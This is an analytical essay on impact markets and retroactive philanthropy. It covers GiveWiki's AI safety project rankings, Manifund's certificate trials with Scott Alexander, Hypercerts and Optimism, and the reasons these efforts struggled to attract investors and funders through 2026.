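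For those ratings, evaluators divided an imaginary 1,000 impact credits among the projects in proportion to how much good each had done. They were told to ignore each project's cost, to consider whether somebody else would have done the work anyway, and to follow the ex ante rule, so that a bad project could not score well through luck. The team averaged and rescaled the results. The following table shows the credits and support scores for some of the 21 projects.

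| Project | Credits | Support score |
|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | 1,768 | 213 |
| AI Safety Events | 1,457 | not above 200 |
| Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research | 842 | above 200 |
| AI Safety Support | 695 | 212 |
| Rational Animations | 601 | 212 |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | 490 | 213 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 96 | above 200 |

FAR AI, a research organisation, received 18 times as many credits as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which came last, but their support scores differed by less than 13 points. A project's credits raised the scores of the donors who had backed it, and those donors then gave more weight to every project they supported. The credits helped the project only through donors who had registered their gifts. AI Safety Events, which had organised two gatherings for safety researchers around the machine learning conference NeurIPS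 in 2022, came second in credits but did not appear among the recommendations because it had too few registered donations. Drescher asked its past donors to register. The Alignment Research Center had a support score of 212 even though evaluators had not rated it in this round.

Caleb Parikh, a grantmaker at EA Funds, commented that he did not know how the ranking had been made, what it meant or how much to learn from it. He asked whether the published remarks on each project covered the main reasons for its score. The remarks on AI Safety Support, for example, praised its Slack workspace and described a page of links as useful but out of date. Drescher advised him not to focus on the credits, which were mainly meant to establish donors' records, and quoted the instructions to evaluators. Parikh then asked whether the result meant that FAR AI and AI Safety Events had done a similar amount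 of good over the past year. Drescher said yes, except that the events were from 2022.

Drescher replied that the team lacked the data to take cost into account, and also argued that donors to an overpriced project had already lost out because they could have used the money better elsewhere. This is true of donor scores. If two projects earn 1,000 credits each and one costs $100,000 and the other $1 million, a $100,000 gift funds all of the first but only a tenth of the second, so it earns roughly ten times as many points at the first. But someone using the list of credits to decide where to give also needs to know what the work cost, which the list does not include.

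The support scores were no help with that question either, because they did not account for how much more money a project could use. Drescher had tried setting a funding goal of about $100,000 for each project and discounting later gifts ten times as steeply, but the ranking hardly changed. The site's donation records were also incomplete, so projects that kept poor records would have looked the neediest.

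A reader of the talk had raised a more basic objection, that evaluators can reward only what they can see, so a system like this may draw researchers towards safe, presentable work and away from ideas that matter more but whose value nobody can yet judge. Drescher answered that other funders also rely on visible records, and that people who went without this money would mostly leave AI safety rather than do something better within it. Drescher added that the sums were too small to change anyone's plans, since they barely persuaded founders to spend five minutes posting a proposal. That last point is a good defence of a small platform, but it would no longer hold if the platform succeeded. The November results only partly support the objection. The Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research, which gives people a cheap place to live and work, came third even though one evaluator found its direct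 outputs unimpressive. Another evaluator valued it as a place to live if no job turned up. But some evaluators hesitated to score a well-regarded podcast interview highly because few people had heard it yet.

The evaluators also had no obvious way to give a project a negative score for harm. The April FAQ had suggested that evaluators ask how much they would pay to undo a harmful piece of work, which would give it a negative value. But an evaluator dividing 1,000 credits among projects could not give a harmful one less than zero. One evaluator worried that a FAR AI paper on generating computer code had done harm by making AI systems more capable, but could express this only by giving FAR AI fewer credits.

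### Whose judgement, and whose money

*The GiveWiki's Top Picks in AI Safety for the Giving Season* (Drescher, 2023) reports data on 220 donors and 88 projects as of December 2023. Only 36 donors had entered their own records or sent them in. The team took the rest from public sources, including the grants of Open Philanthropy, the largest foundation in the field, and of the Future Fund. Of the 92 donors with a score above zero, the top three were Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the defunct Future Fund.

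The site therefore mostly repeated the opinions of the large funders whose blind spots it was supposed to correct. Drescher said that the top three recommendations, FAR AI, the Simon Institute and the Alignment Research Center, mainly reflected popularity with professional grantmakers. For donors who wanted something less conventional, Drescher suggested three projects with scores of 209 and little or no such backing. One was the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Open Philanthropy had 29% of the influence on the score, Tallinn had 10% and seven other donors shared the rest. These figures are based on gifts in the donors' records, not money that the site had brought in.

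GoodX tried to attract more knowledgeable donors by showing them how much money they might influence. In May 2023, *Play Regrantor* (Drescher and Colbourn, 2023) invited readers to "move up to $250,000" to their favourite projects. About $200,000 of this was the combined annual budget of donors who had said they might use the site but had committed nothing. Greg Colbourn had firmly committed the other $50,000 to projects working towards a moratorium on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. Unlike the Future Fund's regrantors, those who accepted received no budget. They registered their own donations and hoped that others would follow.

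The uncommitted total grew to $391,000 from 38 donors later in 2023, when Drescher guessed that "maybe 10%" of the donors would follow through. That would have raised about $39,000, an average of less than $1,000 for each of the roughly 50 projects then on the site, though Drescher thought the top projects might hope for $10,000 or more. By December the total was over $700,000 from more than 50 donors, which would have raised about $70,000 at the same rate.

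There is no public figure for how much of this money reached any project. Drescher described Colbourn as one of the site's biggest donors but did not name a project that had received his money. Donors paid projects directly, so GoodX could not see the payments. So in December Drescher asked anyone who had followed the recommendations to register the donation and select "Our top project ranking" as its source.

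## The project loses momentum, and what similar efforts found (2024 to 2026)

In 2024 Drescher wrote that GoodX had spent the previous year looking for donors and grantmakers who wanted to use GiveWiki, and had found very few. Most of the grantmakers the team knew had lost their funding when FTX collapsed. Others wanted to wait until the system was mature, but it was unlikely to mature without them. Many smaller donors already knew of good projects that needed money and did not need recommendations.

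One reader suspected that people had not heard of the site. Drescher replied that the team had sent cold emails to hundreds of potential donors, approached charities about their donors, given talks at conferences, produced a newsletter and a video, and been mentioned in the newsletter of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income. Drescher had contacted more than 500 people in a year, and about 50 had expressed interest. Five of those 50 answered a follow-up survey, and none had used the platform. With that much outreach, lack of publicity can explain only part of the failure. The survey is weak evidence, because if each interested donor had a 10% chance of following through, as Drescher had guessed in 2023, there would still be a 59% chance that none of the five did.

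Drescher thought that AI safety had too few donors, perhaps around 100. When money is that scarce, projects struggle to find donors, but GiveWiki was built to help donors find projects, which was already easy. Drescher planned to keep the platform running until grantmakers again had more money than obvious places to give it. That might happen if AI safety became a mainstream cause or another billionaire started funding it. The plan for tradable impact credits also had to wait, because it needed approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives in the US, and GoodX could not afford to start the legal process.

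### A market with a guaranteed buyer

Scott Alexander did have a little money for a retroactive round. He had worked through the design in *Impact Markets*, where he gave GoodX's forum contest as an example of the simplest version, a prize without investors.

Alexander worried about who would profit from projects that everyone recognises as good. Suppose a malaria project costs $1 million and will clearly produce $5 million in benefits. If the founder sells all the shares for $1 million, the first buyers can resell them for almost $5 million without contributing any judgement. If the founder auctions the shares, the founder gets rich on money that donors meant for people at risk of malaria. Alexander disliked both outcomes and considered letting investors compete to accept the smallest share. An investor who paid $1 million for 21% of the credit would later receive $1.05 million, and the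 founder would keep the other 79% but could not sell it.

Drescher replied that funders could avoid overpaying if they kept their true valuation secret, offered little at first and raised the offer only until investors began to fund projects. This is sound bargaining advice, but it makes the investors' task harder, because they have to forecast what a success will earn years later without knowing how much the funder values it.

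Alexander also saw a problem with promising a fixed sum. If investors put $10 million into projects that compete for $1 million in prizes, they get back ten cents on the dollar on average. Early investors cannot know how much money will follow theirs.

Alexander's partner was Manifund, which grew out of Manifold Markets, the company that had shared GoodX's purchases in 2022. The Future Fund had given Manifold's charity $500,000 in about April 2022 to let users of the prediction market donate their winnings. According to *What happened to impact markets*, Austin Chen and Rachel Weinberg built the first certificate site in less than two weeks. They and Alexander chose forecasting projects because Alexander, and perhaps Manifold, knew enough about forecasting to act as retro funders.

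The round opened in March 2023 with a promise of at least $20,000. Alexander's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results*, published in Astral Codex Ten, reports that investors spent $33,220 on 18 projects. Six months later, five judges valued each project, and the median valuation set the price. At those prices the certificates were worth $21,125 in total, and only one project had made money. Alexander and Chen then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, which brought the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three. The founders of the two projects with higher offers had kept shares worth $4,324, so investors as a group received at most $26,801 and lost at least 19% of their money.

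The most profitable project was a series of classes on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. Its founder expected about 10 students and got 60. One investor had bought the whole certificate for $300 and received $7,500. The founder had kept no shares, so he received nothing. Alexander regretted this and invited the founder to ask for reimbursement of some of his other expenses.

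On other projects, the investors and judges disagreed. The best-funded project spent $8,000 subsidising prediction markets on Polymarket. It went as planned, but the judges could not see what it added to the many similar markets already there. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news site built around prediction markets, because its founder valued it at $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the judges thought it was worth $6,000. Alexander noted that in an ordinary grants round the founder could have asked for what the site cost.

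Another project, Devansh Mehta's impact market for investigative journalism in India, was unfinished when it was judged. The judges therefore had to predict its results, which retroactive funding is supposed to avoid. One judge valued the work at $50,000, but the other four gave much lower figures and the median was $1,000. Alexander let Mehta and his main investor choose between $1,000 at once and a later valuation of up to $10,000.

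Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10, and a member of Manifund's team suggested 6 in a reply on Astral Codex Ten. The trial showed that such a market can run without anyone cheating or feeling cheated, but it was a poor test of whether investors choose well. There was one group of buyers, a single payment date and a budget of at most $40,000, so investors as a group could not have made much money even with better choices. However, the buyers did not much want the investors' favourite project, and a bigger budget would not have changed that.

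Manifund had little to do during the six months the founders worked. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the Future Fund, suggested that it take up regranting and introduced it to a donor. According to Manifund's *YC W24 Application*, the July 2023 regranting programme had about $1.9 million to distribute. In an early tally, Manifund counted $2.012 million in grants and $45,000 in certificates.

### Three more rounds of certificates

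Manifund kept experimenting with certificates and reviewed three further rounds in spring 2024. In the first, Manifold paid $16,000 for 12 projects that served its own community. Its staff made offers every month so that founders wouldn't have to wait long. Nobody accepted one until the last month, because each offer covered only the work done so far and the finished work was expected to be worth more. The staff also grew tired of evaluating, and the final valuations came a month late.

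This round also used an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, so that investors could trade without finding a partner. Manifund reported that all its prices were too high, perhaps because people could not bet against a project unless they already owned part of it. GoodX's 2022 design included short selling, which might have helped. The best projects had raised no money in advance, so Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked as well.

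The second round, an essay competition with the newsletter ChinaTalk, offered $6,000 in prizes and attracted no investors. Entrants found the certificates confusing.

The third was much more ambitious. Alexander's 2024 grants programme gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects and offered rejected applicants a place in an impact market. Five retroactive funders agreed to consider the results a year later: the next round of Alexander's own grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and three funds for long-term risks, animal welfare and the effective altruism community.

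Investors nevertheless put only about $50,000 into 12 projects. Halfway through, Manifund noticed the low interest and recruited 24 people to invest $500 each of a donor's money. The donor added $5,000 for one of them, whose comments had impressed him, and the group helped allocate about $17,000 in total. If the $50,000 includes this money, about a third of it was invested by people who weren't risking their own. Most of the recruits enjoyed the work, but some found the valuations and auctions extremely confusing, and some disliked being asked to seek a profit.

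Interest may have been low because the most obviously good projects had already received grants, and the rest covered so many subjects that investors found them hard to compare. Another possible reason is that Manifund's rules only allowed investors to donate their profits to charity.

The promise of payment was vague too. The retro funders had agreed to value each project as if it were a new grant application that was certain to succeed. Grantmakers usually decide whether to pay what an applicant asks for, and rarely work out the most they would be willing to pay. If the rule meant paying a project's cost, investors would break even on successes and lose their money on failures. It could also have meant paying the funder's maximum, but nobody had published that number. A year later, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds*, Alexander called the rule "meaningless/underspecified",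 because judges would now have a record of success to consider. He wondered whether to ask experts what the results were worth or to disguise the finished projects as new applications.

By then Manifund had lost some of its enthusiasm. It wrote in the 2024 review that it had struggled to interest investors and had not found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions. GoodX had found hardly any retro funders. This round had five, but investors were still scarce.

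### Hypercerts and Optimism

A hypercert is a standard digital record of a piece of work. It includes what was done, when and by whom, what effects the work had and over what period, and which rights the hypercert's owner holds. David Dalrymple introduced the idea in 2022, and Protocol Labs, a company that makes open internet software, helped develop it.

A GoodX certificate had a narrower purpose. Drescher described it as a "right to retroactive funding", a claim to part of any prize the project won. The owner of a hypercert might have only the right to display it in public. Projects can sell hypercerts before or after the work, or give them to donors as thanks, and the standard does not require anyone to buy them. Protocol Labs hoped that funders would buy them for prestige or because of earlier commitments, such as a pledge to spend $5 million on biodiversity every six months for ten years.

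The two projects were in direct contact. Drescher wrote in 2022 that GoodX used the hypercert standard and wanted to stay compatible with Protocol Labs' system. Protocol Labs listed *Toward Impact Markets* among the earlier writings on the subject. They differed on how to describe a project's effects. Protocol Labs wanted owners to be able to split a hypercert, so that one funder could pay for a project's carbon savings and another for its health benefits. GoodX wanted evaluators to judge a project's overall effect, because a project can do good in one area at the expense of another. Drescher reported in 2023 that the Hypercerts team had promised that evaluators would consider all effects, regardless of which ones a record listed.

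The Hypercerts Foundation, which now develops the standard, is more cautious about harm than GoodX was. Its *Retrospective Impact Funding* advises against retroactive funding for any work that could do significant harm, because an open system without government backing cannot make anyone pay for the damage. It refers readers to Givoli and Cotton-Barratt's objections, and its advice would rule out much of the AI safety work that worried them. The foundation also recommends ordinary grants where people already know what a project will achieve, for the same reason Drescher thought safe projects unsuitable.

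Hypercerts spread much further than GoodX's certificates. The Hypercerts team counted almost 40,000 hypercerts with more than 30,000 owners in a funding application, *End User Experience & Adoption*. Many of these worked more like receipts than investments, because the first pilots gave hypercerts to people who had donated through the platform Gitcoin or to a gathering called Zuzalu. In June 2024 the Hypercerts Foundation reported that it had distributed $60,000 in matching funds that year in a round for 35 projects building on the standard.

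The foundation has since moved away from blockchains. During 2025 it rebuilt the system on the AT Protocol, the open technology behind the social network Bluesky, and Hypercerts Foundation's *The Moment is Ripe for Hypercerts* announced real-world uses for 2026. The foundation's website now presents hypercerts as shared records where projects add their work and evaluators add evidence, so that funders can decide where to give. This system resembles GiveWiki more than the market GoodX first designed. The foundation still hopes that new ways of distributing money will follow, including "collective markets" (Hypercerts Foundation, 2025).

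The Hypercerts team had sent its application to Optimism, the Ethereum-based network that pays for useful work after the fact. Finding a buyer is simpler there than in the other schemes, because Optimism pays for work that helps its own network, and nobody has to persuade a charitable foundation to change how it gives. The team therefore argued that its pilots had brought in new users, many of whom made their first transactions on Optimism through them.

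Drescher thought a for-profit company in a growing industry could use the same method. But when Drescher made the comparison in 2023, Optimism rewarded people for useful work they had already done, without involving investors. Recipients therefore had to fund their work some other way until the reward came, which is hard for the independent researchers GoodX wanted to help. Drescher was describing the scheme as an outside observer and did not know how Optimism evaluated the work.

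### Manifund's view in 2026

In 2026 Chen proposed a session on the future of impact markets at a conference where Christiano and Alexander were among the speakers, but nobody signed up. In *What happened to impact markets*, he concluded that Manifund's plan to prove the idea through small trials had failed because few people have the skills of a good early-stage investor, and organising them costs too much when the sums are small. He thought language models might lower this cost by helping to price unusual assets.

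Chen suggested that founders could get many of the same benefits by starting an ordinary company or a public benefit corporation instead of a nonprofit. A small fund such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund would buy shares at the start. If the work went well, a large funder such as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, could pay the company a prize, or buy shares at a higher price and let the early investors sell theirs. Courts and investors already know how to handle shares, so nobody would have to invent new contracts.

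Drescher had considered a similar arrangement in 2022, in which think tanks would be public benefit corporations, investors would buy their stock, and certificates would be simple products that the think tanks sold, like bottles of wine. Drescher saw that an independent researcher would have to start a corporation for a blog, a drawback that also applies to Chen's proposal. Shares also tie investors to everything a company does, whereas a certificate covers one piece of work. Chen's proposal is better suited to new organisations that plan several projects than to the small, one-off projects that GoodX most wanted to reach. It also doesn't help existing nonprofits, which do much of the work in AI safety, because they cannot sell shares.

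For their sake, Chen still wanted to demonstrate impact markets, at first with play money. Manifund would publish its calculations of how much good different groups had done, as the charity evaluator GiveWell did in its early years, and hope to earn donors' trust. It might start by comparing funds rather than individual charities. GiveWiki's evaluators had tried something similar when they divided imaginary credits among projects. Chen was more hopeful about the timing because he expected large amounts of AI money to enter philanthropy, which is roughly the change Drescher had decided in 2024 to wait for.

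The first of a commenter's two objections was that most of the work funded this way would have happened anyway. GoodX's contest supports this, since only three of its 20 entries were new, and so does the Base Rate Times. But nobody had invested beforehand in either case. The objection is weaker when a seed investor pays for work that the founder could not otherwise afford, and none of the trials measured how often that happened.

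The second objection was that people have little incentive to do good work if they are unsure that anyone will pay for it. The two rounds with Alexander fit this. In one, he had promised at least $20,000 for forecasting projects, and investors spent $33,220. In the other, the retro funders gave away millions of dollars a year but had reserved no fixed sum for certificates, and investors spent only about $50,000. The rounds differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

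The commenter proposed limiting a market to a small group (such as the graduates of one fellowship), giving successful grantees extra money to spend freely, or paying generously for large amounts of finished work. Chen responded to these proposals but not to the objections behind them. He thought a small market was reasonable, though at some point it becomes just a prize. He hoped for a single system that could eventually reward good work of every kind. Large funders were already giving successful organisations money to spend freely, but he wanted those organisations' early backers to be repaid as well. He also liked the idea of large retroactive payments, and wrote that Manifund had little money of its own but would help anyone who wanted to make them.
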